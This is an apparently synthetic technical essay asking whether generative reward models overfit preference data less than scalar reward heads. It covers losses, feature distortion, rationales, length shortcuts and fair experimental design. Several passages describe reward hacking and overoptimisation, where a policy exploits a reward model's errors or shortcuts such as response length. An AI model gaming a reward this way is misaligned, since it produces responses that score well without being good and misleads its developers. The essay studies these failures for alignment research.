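# Do generative reward models overfit preference data less than scalar reward heads?

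## Scalar and generative reward models, and what overfitting to preferences means

A reward model estimates how good a language model's response is. Developers need one because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a fitting tone, is hard to write down as a rule, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect these choices, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. The reward is at best a proxy for the real objective (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so training can build the reward model's errors into the policy's behavior.

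The standard reward model is scalar, meaning it outputs a single number. Since 2024, a growing number of papers have used generative reward models, which write their judgment as text, often after some written reasoning. Several groups have claimed that generative models overfit less to the preferences in their training data. Whether this is true depends partly on what "overfit" means, and researchers use the word for quite different failures.

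### One preference pair, three models

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response the annotator preferred. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The preferred response is A, because the user asked for two animals and B lists three.

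A scalar reward model starts from an ordinary language model. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes a vector called the hidden state, which its output layer normally turns into a probability for every possible next token. The developer replaces the output layer with a small linear layer, the reward head, which maps the hidden state at the last token to one number. The model scores each response in a separate pass, so it might return 1.2 for the prompt with response A and 0.4 for the prompt with response B. Many papers call scalar reward models discriminative reward models.

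To learn from the label, the model needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability of A is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability of A would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, since the formula uses only the gap. The loss never reaches zero. At a gap of 3 it is still about 0.05, so training keeps widening the gap for pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

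A less common variant of the scalar model takes both responses at once and outputs one number for the pair. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained this variant and the standard scalar model on their own datasets for text creation, mathematics and code, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

An answer-only model keeps the language model's original output layer. Its input is an instruction to compare two answers, followed by the user's question and both responses under the labels A and B. The next token is the verdict. Training uses the same next-token loss as ordinary language-model training, applied to that one token:

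loss = −log P(verdict = A | question, response A, response B)

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.69, the loss is 0.37, as in the scalar example. When nearly all the probability falls on the two verdict tokens, the probability of "A" is approximately σ(z_A − z_B), where z_A and z_B are the network's raw outputs for the two tokens, so the loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. The models differ in that pretraining has already shaped the answer-only model's output layer, whereas the scalar model's reward head usually starts from random values. The answer-only model also processes the two responses together.

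A reasoning model also ends with a verdict but writes a rationale first. On the ocean question, the trained reasoning model of Mahan and colleagues wrote that response A lacks depth and that B gives more detail, but then noted that the user had asked for two species and B named three, and chose A. An untrained judge, a language model only prompted to compare the responses, considered helpfulness, depth and level of detail and chose B. The experimenters picked this example to show a success, so it illustrates the format but proves little.

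Formally, the rationale is an intermediate variable. The probability of a verdict is a sum over every rationale the model might write:

P(verdict | pair) = Σ P(verdict | rationale, pair) × P(rationale | pair)

Nobody can compute that sum over all possible texts. In practice developers sample one rationale, or several.

Generative reward models can score a single response instead of comparing a pair. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also describes models that grade one response, for instance three points out of five, and explain the grade. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had their model examine one solution at a time and answer whether it was correct, and they used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

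### From a verdict to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. A scalar model outputs one directly, while a generative model that compares pairs outputs a preference, which developers must convert into a number.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe the usual conversion. The policy first produces a reference response to the prompt by taking its most probable token at every step. The generative model then compares each new response with that reference, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the new response being better. Mahan and colleagues show how this relates to scalar scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of beating the reference equal the difference between the two rewards:

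log(p / (1 − p)) = r(response) − r(reference)

A verdict probability of 0.69 therefore corresponds to a gap of 0.8, as before.

The probability of the verdict token works less well as a reward once the model reasons in writing. If a rationale ends by calling response A more suitable, the next token is almost certain. Wang and colleagues report that verdict probabilities often collapse after explicit reasoning and make poorly calibrated rewards. Sampling several rationales restores some gradation. If 24 of 32 sampled judgments favour a response, its vote share is 0.75, regardless of the confidence of each verdict. Mahan and colleagues take a majority vote over 32 samples. Zhang and colleagues also use 32 samples and refer to majority voting, but they compute the average probability of "Yes".

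A third conversion uses win counts instead of probabilities. The policy produces a group of responses, the generative model compares them with each other, and each response earns a reward in proportion to its number of wins. Unlike scalar scores, these comparisons can form a cycle. The model may rank the first response above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Wang and colleagues resolve such cycles by looking for the ranking that agrees best with all the votes.

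### How a model learns to reason before its verdict

Preference datasets usually contain verdicts but no rationales, so the developer of a reasoning model has to get rationales from another source. The simplest method is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or a stronger language model write the rationales, sometimes after seeing the correct verdict, and the reasoning model learns to reproduce the rationale and the verdict token by token.

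In the Self-Taught Reasoner method (STaR), the model samples its own rationales and verdicts instead of relying on an outside writer. The developer discards samples whose verdict disagrees with the label and trains the model on the rest, usually repeating the process for several rounds. The filter is weak when there are only two possible verdicts, because a random guess passes half the time. Zhang and colleagues found that rationales filtered this way were often poor, and improved them by showing the rationale writer a reference solution.

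Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also uses incorrect judgments. For each preference pair, the developer takes one judgment with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, and trains the model to make the first more probable relative to the second, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Ye and colleagues sampled eight judgments per preference pair. Sometimes all eight reach the same verdict, which leaves no right and wrong judgments to pair, so they also told the model which response to favour, once correctly and once incorrectly, and used the two resulting judgments as a training pair.

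The fourth recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes a group of judgments on the same pair and receives a reward for each correct verdict. The algorithm then computes a weight for each judgment by subtracting the group's mean reward from the judgment's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight judgments are correct and a correct verdict earns 1, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct judgment gets a weight of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes judgments with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. All of these recipes are still in use. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, compares SFT, DPO and GRPO versions of a judge that writes a critique and then picks A or B.

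DPO has another use, which invites confusion. Developers more often apply it to the policy itself, training it directly on the preferred and rejected responses with no separate reward model. Such a policy still defines a reward implicitly:

implicit reward = β log [P_policy(response | prompt) / P_reference(response | prompt)]

Here β is a constant and the reference is the model before training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) accordingly lists implicit reward models separately from discriminative and generative ones. An implicit reward model has no added reward head and does not generate a judgment. Its score reflects how much more likely the policy is than the reference to generate the response.

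In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward fits the training data but generalises worse than an explicitly trained reward model. Its accuracy was 3% lower on average across five test settings with distribution shifts, and 7% lower at worst. This result does not count against generative reward models as defined here, but it does suggest that leaving out the reward head is not enough on its own to make a reward generalise.

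### What "overfitting" refers to

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on fresh examples from the same source. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, credit Ouyang and colleagues (2022) with observing that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can rise after a single epoch, or one pass through the training data. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to stop after one epoch for this reason. He also describes how overlapping comparisons caused overfitting in the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model overfit when these heavily overlapping pairs were scattered through the dataset as if they were independent.

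Zhu and colleagues give a toy example of how a reward model overfits to preferences. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second a thousand times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first option beats the third in that single comparison with probability 0.73. Whichever option wins, widening the gap in its favor always lowers the training loss, so the fitted gap grows without limit and the model approaches complete certainty from one noisy label. The gap grows in the wrong direction 27% of the time. Held-out loss is very high when labels contradict such a confident prediction. Held-out accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, so it can stay level while the loss climbs.

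A reward model can pass that test and still do badly on preference pairs from a different source, topic or style. *PaTaRM* (2025) calls this kind of tendency in scalar models "distributional overfitting". *GRAM* (2025) bases its case for generative models on the finding that the scalar model does better on in-distribution data but the generative model does better on other data.

Other work uses the word "overfitting", or the idea, for reliance on shortcuts, which are features such as length that predict the training labels without being what makes a response good. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies a scalar model that learned to exploit surface cues in a public preference dataset, and stresses that the cues there "genuinely predict the chosen response". Held-out pairs from the same source cannot expose the problem, since the shortcut works on them as well. Exposing it takes pairs in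 which the cue favours the worse response, such as the ocean question, where a model that has learned to favour longer answers picks B. Shortcuts are one cause of poor out-of-distribution accuracy, though a model may also fail on new data because the subject is unfamiliar.

Overoptimisation involves a second model, the policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, during training, the policy's score under the learned reward model typically keeps improving, while its true quality improves for a while and then often declines. Since asking people to judge every response would cost too much, experiments usually follow a design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. A separate and generally much larger reward model, the reference evaluator, replaces the annotators. It labels the training pairs and later scores the policy's responses, and the experiment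 treats those scores as the responses' true quality.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that models "overfit to the reward function", by which they mean that the policy overfits. This is still connected to the reward model overfitting to preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treats two things as separate sources of exploitable reward, namely responses unlike anything in the preference data, which a policy produces during training, and spurious correlations, which it can use as shortcuts to reward. In the toy case above, a policy that fully optimises the fitted rewards settles on the worthless third option 27% of the time. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs only roughly predicts how a reward model will hold up, because training steers the policy towards whichever responses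 the reward model overrates.

### The claim

The claim developed in the second half of 2024. In August, Zhang and colleagues argued that verifiers which write their verdict, preferably after reasoning, outperform scalar ones, including on problems harder than those in training. Their labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so their results apply to preferences only by analogy. In October, Mahan and colleagues extended the argument to preference data, reporting that generative models roughly match Bradley-Terry models in distribution and outperform them out of distribution. Ye and colleagues argued the same month that scalar models learn a dataset's biases and that training on rationales acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting those biases too closely.

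The claim compares a scalar and a generative reward model trained from the same base language model on the same preference pairs. When the two have similar in-distribution accuracy, the generative model is claimed to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy and to depend less on shortcuts peculiar to the training data. A stronger version adds that a policy trained against the generative model will show less overoptimisation. Mahan and colleagues did not test the stronger version. They called their out-of-distribution results a promising sign and named reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, as a subject for further work.

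The claim also contains two comparisons that need separate evidence. Comparing a scalar model with an answer-only model tests the effect of writing the verdict, while comparing an answer-only model with a reasoning model tests the effect of the reasoning. An experiment that compares only a scalar model with a reasoning model changes both, so the result cannot be attributed to either. Mahan et al. and Ye et al. each trained an answer-only model as well, so their experiments provide evidence on both comparisons.

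## Theoretical reasons to expect a difference

There are three arguments, based on the written verdict, that generative reward models overfit less than scalar reward heads. First, a reward head starts from random values and may damage the network beneath it. Second, judging two responses together is harder than scoring one, which may discourage overfitting. Third, the verdict tokens already have a meaning from pretraining, so the model does not have to learn what "better" means from scratch. A fourth argument is that the rationale might tie the verdict to reasons that hold outside the training data.

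None of these arguments appeals to the loss function, since the two kinds of model minimise nearly the same one.

### The loss has the same form

*GRAM* shows this with a short derivation that also covers label smoothing, a common way to stop a model from becoming too certain. Let d be the difference between the network's raw outputs for the verdict tokens "A" and "B", and take a pair whose label is A. Without smoothing, the target is probability 1 for "A". With smoothing e, the target is 1 − e for "A" and e for "B", so the loss becomes

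loss = −(1 − e) log σ(d) − e log σ(−d)

Because log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, this simplifies to

loss = −log σ(d) + e·d

When e is zero, only the first term, the Bradley-Terry loss, remains. The second term penalises wide gaps. The total loss is lowest where σ(d) = 1 − e, which for e = 0.1 means a gap of about 2.2. Widening the gap further raises the loss, so a single noisy label can no longer push the predicted probability towards 1.

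The derivation includes only the two verdict tokens, A and B. Ordinary next-token training covers the whole vocabulary, which adds the term −log(P(A) + P(B)) to the loss. This term falls to nearly zero once the model reliably answers with one of the two letters.

In *GRAM*'s own tests, smoothing raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, from 82.1% to 83.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, e = 0.01 gave the highest in-distribution accuracy and e = 0.1 the highest accuracy on RewardBench. A developer can also add the term e·d to a scalar model by letting d be the difference between the two scores. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) did so with e = 0.1, and the results were mixed. With 40,000 training pairs, for example, average accuracy on RewardBench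 rose from 68.2% to 72.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 64.5% to 61.1% for a 2-billion-parameter one.

If the generative model has an advantage, then, its source must be the starting weights, the input or the rationale.

### A random head can distort pretrained features

Write the scalar model's score as r = u·h, with h for the hidden state at the last token and u for the weights of the reward head. For one preference pair, let g = σ(r_rejected − r_preferred), the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. A step of gradient descent has two effects:

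- the head u moves in the direction g(h_preferred − h_rejected)
- the rest of the network, called the backbone, receives a signal to move h_preferred along +g·u and h_rejected along −g·u

The second effect causes the problem. At the start of training, u points in a random direction unrelated to quality, but training starts rearranging the backbone's features along it before the head has learned a useful direction. Pretraining built those features from far more varied text than any preference dataset contains, while the rearrangement only has to work on the training pairs. Yang and colleagues call this feature distortion, an idea they take from Kumar and colleagues (2022), who studied it in theory and on computer vision tasks.

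In an answer-only model, the difference between the output layer's weights for "A" and for "B" serves as u. Those weights come from pretraining, so the early updates should follow a direction the network already uses to output a choice.

Yang and colleagues tested whether distortion occurs in reward models by comparing an ordinary scalar model with one whose backbone they froze. Freezing the backbone prevents distortion because only the head can learn. They built both on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained them on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. For out-of-distribution tests, they used HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes their remedy, a regularised scalar model.

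| Training pairs | Scalar model | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | regularised | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | regularised | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
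| 400,000 | ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | regularised | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The evidence for distortion is thin. With 8,000 pairs, freezing the backbone helped only on HHH-Alignment, and the two models tied on MT-Bench. With more data, the ordinary model did better on every benchmark. The frozen model also had a two-layer head while the ordinary model had a single linear layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

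### A scalar head that keeps the language model's output layer

The remedy worked better than the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues kept the original output layer next to the new reward head, with both reading the same hidden states, and trained the two together:

total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

In the version that they recommend, the second part rewards the model for still being able to write the preferred response:

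text-generation loss = −log σ(β log P(preferred response | prompt))

The paper sets α to 0.01 and β to 0.1. If the model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −100, which is ordinary for a text of some length, the text-generation loss is about 10 and adds 0.1 to the total after weighting. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 at the start of training, when the two scores are about equal. The added term is therefore modest, but it acts on the same hidden states and discourages changes that would ruin them for generating text.

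Yang and colleagues derive the method from an adversarial objective in which a policy is optimized to find responses that the reward model overrates, while the reward model is trained to limit how much the policy can gain. The optimal policy has a known formula, which multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. Substituting this formula turns the objective into the ordinary reward loss plus two text-generation losses, one identical to DPO's and one that raises the probability of preferred responses. The reward fully determines the policy in the derivation, but in the actual model the policy has its own output layer and shares only the hidden states, so the derivation motivates the method without guaranteeing that it resists an adversary.

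As the table shows, the gains were larger out of distribution than in distribution. With 400,000 pairs, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on Unified-Feedback, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. The regularised models in the table had a two-layer head, which could account for some of the gain. But a version with a linear head, built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, also raised the RewardBench average, from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000 pairs and from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000.

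In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had a reference evaluator label 20,000 pairs, flipped a quarter of the labels at random and trained each reward model on the result. They then used the reward models in best-of-n sampling and in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of the reward models led to worse overoptimisation than with clean labels. With the regularised model, the policy's score under the reference evaluator peaked above 1.0, on a scale where the untrained policy starts at zero, and did not fall much afterwards. Random flips test whether a model memorises errors. They are unrelated to length or style, so the experiment does not show whether the regularisation also protects against shortcuts.

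The method has been less reliable elsewhere. *GRAM* applied it to scalar models built on two Llama models. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 74.1% to 77.4%, still below that of an answer-only model trained on the same pairs. At 3 billion, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.2% on RewardBench and by almost four points on HHH-Alignment. The weight α may partly explain this, since Yang and colleagues found that their own linear-head version needed a value ten times smaller than the default.

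These results are mixed evidence for the claim about generative models. They support the idea that ordinary scalar training discards something useful in the pretrained network, but they also show that a scalar model can keep some of it without writing a verdict. They do not establish that the random head causes the problem, because the added loss both protects old features and trains the model on the preferred responses. A more direct test would give the scalar head a sensible starting direction and change nothing else.

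### Comparing two responses as a harder task

*GRAM* offers a different explanation. Mapping one response to a score is easy for a capable language model, and the ranking loss gives a strong signal, so the model can fit the training pairs without learning much that transfers. A generative model has to read an instruction and two responses in a single sequence. On this account, the inputs are more varied and "noisier", the task is harder, and the model has to generalise to succeed.

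"Noisier" here refers to the inputs, since the labels are the same. Random variation in inputs can act as a regulariser, but this format may not add much of it. An instruction that is the same for every pair adds no variation. Swapping the order of the two responses creates a second version of each example, but this doesn't help a scalar model, because it scores the responses separately and its loss is the same in either order. A generative model has to learn this symmetry and often does so imperfectly, so *GRAM* runs each comparison in both orders and averages the results.

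The joint input also gives a generative model more freedom, which usually means more ways to overfit. A standard scalar model can only express preferences of the form r(A) − r(B), which rules out cycles and any preference for whichever response comes first. A generative model can represent both, along with every ranking the scalar model can. A harder task may also push a model towards shortcuts such as response length, which is easy to detect even when correctness is hard to judge.

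The difference between in-distribution and other data in *GRAM*'s results fits this argument and feature distortion equally well, and no experiment in the paper distinguishes between them. The closest available test is Ye and colleagues' scalar variant, which has the joint input but no verdict tokens. It did not beat the standard scalar model on their own datasets, which weakens the argument but does not show what happens out of distribution.

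### What one training step changes

The effect of the output format is easier to see when the backbone stays fixed. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, made this assumption and calculated how a training step on one preference pair changes the score of a new response. For a scalar model with learning rate η, the result is

change in score = η g h_new · (h_preferred − h_rejected)

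A training step on a preference pair raises the scalar head's reward for a new response if that response's hidden state is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. The exact words matter only through the hidden state, so a paraphrase with a similar hidden state gains about as much reward. Shortcuts can generalize in the same way: if the pair's hidden states differ mainly in a component that tracks length, the step raises the reward for length in other responses too.

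Razin and colleagues wanted to explain why DPO's implicit reward generalises worse than a reward head. When training on one response changes the implicit reward of another, the change depends partly on which tokens the two share, and a step that raises the reward of one response can lower that of a paraphrase. They prove that in the extreme case where every response is a single token, the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that were not among the training responses, however long training lasts, because the output-layer weights for those tokens never change. A scalar model can rank the same pairs correctly if the hidden states are well organised.

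An answer-only model also uses the language model's output layer, so it might seem to share this weakness. It does not, because it uses the layer only for the verdict, and the same few verdict tokens occur throughout training. Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to a model that reads one response and answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether it is good. Their general formula contains the probabilities of all tokens. If nearly all the probability falls on "Yes" and "No", it reduces to

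change in d_new ≈ 2η [(1 − p_preferred) h_new · h_preferred − p_rejected h_new · h_rejected]

Here d is the raw output for "Yes" minus that for "No", and p is the probability of "Yes" for each training response. As in the scalar model, similarity to the preferred response raises the score and similarity to the rejected response lowers it. The main difference is that each response has its own weight, while the scalar model applies the common factor g to both. Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions for linear heads also hold for generative models, in theory and in experiments. Those conclusions compare both models with the implicit reward, so they do not show which of the two generalises better.

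The same calculation works for an answer-only model that compares two responses in one input. For a training pair whose label is A, and again counting only the two verdict tokens,

change in d_new ≈ 2η P(verdict = B) h_new · h_pair

where h_pair is the hidden state just before the verdict. Only the difference between the output-layer weights for "A" and "B" affects the verdict, and that difference is a single vector, just like u in a reward head. With a fixed backbone, an answer-only model is therefore a linear head that reads a different hidden state and starts from a different place. Writing the verdict as a word contributes nothing beyond that.

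### Starting from pretrained knowledge of quality

The starting point may still matter. A language model's pretraining data includes reviews, corrections, exam feedback and arguments about which answer is right, and the model can often pick the better response sensibly when instructed to, before any training on preferences. *GRAM* provides some evidence from a variant trained to generate pairs of responses to a prompt, without labels showing which was better. The variant still ranked responses at a level the paper calls comparable with the full model's, although it needed a fixed suffix on the input to make it output a verdict. It is unclear how much of this ability comes from pretraining, since the instruction-tuned Llama model it started from had already been through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

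A scalar model inherits the same backbone, so it also has access to much of this knowledge. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a new head on a frozen backbone scored between 66% and 70% on the out-of-distribution tests. But the scalar model lacks the instruction that prepares the hidden state for a judgment and the output weights that already turn that state into a choice.

A small hypothetical example shows how long such a head start can last. For each pair of responses, correctness c is +1 if response A is correct and −1 if response B is, and length l is +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. All four combinations are equally common. The annotators care equally about correctness and length, and choose A with log-odds c + l. They therefore choose the correct response 88% of the time when it is longer and half the time when it is shorter.

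The reward model has one weight for each property and computes d = w_c·c + w_l·l. One version starts with weights (0, 0) and knows nothing. The other starts with (2, 0), so it already favours correct answers and ignores length. At learning rate 1, a gradient step on the average loss adds to each weight the average of

(P(annotator chooses A) − σ(d)) × property

For the version that starts at (0, 0), σ(d) is 0.5 everywhere and cancels out of the average. The average for correctness is then (0.88 + 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.12) / 4 = 0.19. Length gives the same number, so the weights become (0.19, 0.19). The labels also add 0.19 to each of the other version's weights, but its correctness weight loses 0.38 because its predictions favor correctness more strongly than the annotators do. Its weights become (1.81, 0.19).

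Now give both versions a pair in which the correct response is the shorter one. The first computes 0.19 − 0.19 = 0 and gives the correct response a probability of 0.50. The second computes 1.81 − 0.19 = 1.62, which is a probability of about 0.83. Further steps wear the difference away:

| Gradient steps | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
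| 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| convergence | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both versions end at weights (1, 1), the values that reproduce the annotators' choices. Both have learned the annotators' preference for length, but neither has overfitted in the usual sense, because each predicts new labels from the same annotators as well as any model could. The good starting point helps only if training is short or something keeps the weights near their starting values. For instance, with a penalty of 0.05 times the squared distance from the starting weights, the second version settles at 0.64, about where it would be after five steps without the penalty.

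Razin and colleagues prove something similar for the case in which a linear head can rank every training pair correctly. The loss then has no minimum, and the head's weights keep growing. But with fixed hidden states and a small enough learning rate, their direction approaches that of the smallest weights that rank every training pair correctly by a gap of at least 1, whatever the initial values were. After enough steps, the initial values no longer affect which response scores higher, except where that direction gives both responses the same score.

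The argument could still hold in practice. Developers usually train reward models for a single epoch, as Lambert notes, which may well count as short. They also usually train the backbone, and a large network can fit the same labels in many ways. Its starting point can influence which fit it reaches, even after long training. Still, the example yields a testable prediction. An advantage that comes from the starting weights should shrink as training goes on, most of all on pairs where the annotators' habits conflict with quality.

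### Does a rationale force the verdict to rest on reasons?

The case for reasoning rests on the idea that a stated reason transfers to new prompts better than a pattern in the labels. In the question about ocean animals, the reason "the user asked for two and this response names three" would apply equally to a request for two recipes. A model that has to write its reason before its verdict has to put it into words, and many accidental patterns in a dataset would look odd as reasons, such as preferring a response because it contains more commas.

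The verdict may not depend on the rationale. In the sum over rationales, the verdict has probability P(verdict | rationale, pair), which depends on the pair as well as the rationale. At one extreme, the model ignores its rationale, so the sum reduces to P(verdict | pair) and the reasoning model behaves like an answer-only model. At the other extreme, the verdict depends only on the rationale, but a shortcut can still influence the rationale. For example, a model that favours long responses can describe them as thorough, and its verdict will then follow from that description.

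Most training recipes do little to prevent either outcome. STaR keeps any rationale that ends in the labelled verdict, and GRPO rewards it. In the example with correctness and length, suppose one reasoning model always argues from correctness and another always argues from length. Each agrees with the annotators 88% of the time when the two properties point the same way and 50% of the time when they conflict. Both receive the same average reward, 0.69, so training on verdicts does not favor the first.

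Because of the tie, rewards for matching the label favour neither response on average in the conflicting pairs, so a model that began by arguing from correctness could keep doing so indefinitely. An answer-only model with the same starting habit, trained on the verdict loss, would drift to a probability of 0.50 for each response. But the tie holds only if annotators weigh correctness and length exactly equally. If they weigh length half as much again as correctness, with log-odds c + 1.5l, arguing from length gets an average reward of 0.77 and arguing from correctness 0.65. Training that maximises this reward then favours a model that picks the longer response in every conflict, whereas the verdict loss would still give the correct but shorter response a probability of 0.38. Rewarding verdicts can thus preserve good reasoning or amplify a shortcut, depending on which one the labels favour.

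Imitation trains the rationale directly, because the model learns to reproduce every token of it. The quality of the reasons then depends on who wrote them. A writer who saw the label first may justify it even if it reflects only response length. Reasoning can protect a model from bad labels only if something other than those labels distinguishes good reasons from bad ones, such as the reference solutions that Zhang and colleagues gave to their rationale writer.

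## What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A scalar model and a reasoning model differ in how many responses they read at once, in their output layer, and in whether they write a rationale. To find out which difference matters, an experimenter can train four versions from the same base model on the same preference pairs, changing one thing from each version to the next.

| Arm | Responses in the input | Output | Change from the arm above |
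|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | one | number from a new linear layer | |
| Joint scalar | both | number from a new linear layer | second response |
| Answer-only | both | verdict token | pretrained output layer |
| Reasoning | both | rationale, then verdict token | written reasoning |

Without the joint scalar arm, a comparison of scalar and answer-only models can't separate the effect of including the second response in the input from the effect of writing a verdict. The joint scalar model should receive the same text as the answer-only model, including the instruction. If s is its output, its loss is −log σ(s) when the label is A and −log σ(−s) when the label is B. The two arms then differ in little more than the starting weights of the last layer. An experimenter can check this by adding a fifth arm whose linear layer starts at the difference between the pretrained weights for "A" and "B".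 This arm should behave almost exactly like the answer-only model.

Mahan and colleagues came close to this design. They built every model on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a standard scalar model, an answer-only model, several reasoning models and PairRM, an existing type of reward model that reads both responses together.

### The untrained judge as a baseline

High accuracy on new data may come from skill the base model had before preference training. Suppose that on new data the scalar model reaches 72% and the answer-only model 79%. If the untrained judge reaches 78%, preference training added only one point to the answer-only model, and most of its lead over the scalar model comes from skill the base model already had. If the untrained judge reaches 84%, training made the answer-only model less accurate on new data, though it may still have reduced accuracy less than scalar training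 did. The seven-point lead may be enough for a developer who needs a reward model in either case, but only the comparison with the untrained judge shows whether anything learned from the preferences carried over to new data.

A fair comparison must measure the judge's accuracy before training with two prompts, one for a letter alone and one for a rationale followed by a letter, because requesting a rationale can change accuracy by more than ten points without any training. This gives each generative arm its own baseline. A scalar model has no equivalent baseline because its random linear layer ranks pairs at chance. The closest substitute is a linear layer trained on a frozen backbone.

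### Confounds

*GRAM* averages its generative model's results over both orders of the responses. This can improve accuracy by itself, so a fair comparison should also average the joint scalar model's results over both orders.

Voting is a larger confound. Suppose a single judgment by a reasoning model is right 90% of the time on three fifths of the pairs, 60% of the time on another fifth and 20% of the time on the last fifth. A majority vote over enough samples gets the first two groups right and the last one wrong, which raises accuracy from 70% with one sample to 80%, although the model is unchanged. Voting makes little difference for an answer-only model, because picking the more probable verdict token gives the same result in one pass as a very large vote. A fair report gives the reasoning model's accuracy both with one sample and with a vote, and compares the vote with an ensemble of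 scalar models that uses about as much compute.

Rationales from a stronger model add information that the preference pairs do not contain. If GPT-4 explains each label, the reasoning model learns partly from GPT-4's judgment, while the other models learn only from the annotators. This may not help the reasoning model, since a small model may struggle to imitate reasoning unlike its own, but the comparison is unequal either way. The main experiment should therefore use rationales that the base model wrote itself.

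Self-written rationales add another confound because STaR's filter can reduce the weight of wrong labels. If the model judges a pair correctly nine times out of ten and the label is wrong, only one sample in ten agrees with the label and passes the filter, so the wrong label produces a ninth as many training examples as a correct label would. The scalar model trains on every wrong label at full weight. A reasoning model could therefore resist wrong labels because of the filter alone, rather than its reasoning. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can train the other arms on the pairs that passed the filter, each repeated as often as it passed.

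The four arms cannot all use the same training loss. The first three can share the logistic loss, with label smoothing in all of them or in none, but the reasoning model needs a loss on its text. If the training code averages that loss over tokens, a verdict after a 200-token rationale has about 0.5% of the weight it has in the answer-only model. The reasoning model may then fit the labels more slowly and look less overfitted only because it has trained less. Comparing the arms after one epoch can't reveal this, so it is better to save each arm at many points during training and plot out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. If the arms lie on the same curve, they differ only in how far along it they are.

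Both arms need equal tuning, and giving them the same settings doesn't ensure that. *GRAM* trained its scalar and generative baselines for one epoch at the same learning rate, and Mahan and colleagues used one learning rate for nearly all their models. A randomly initialised linear layer may need a different rate from a pretrained output layer, so a shared rate can accidentally favour one arm. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making scalar models robust to shortcuts, chose its settings by grid search, trying each combination on a fixed list. Each arm should get a search of the same size, and the experimenter should choose its best settings on held-out in-distribution pairs, because choosing them on the out-of-distribution test would turn that test into training data.

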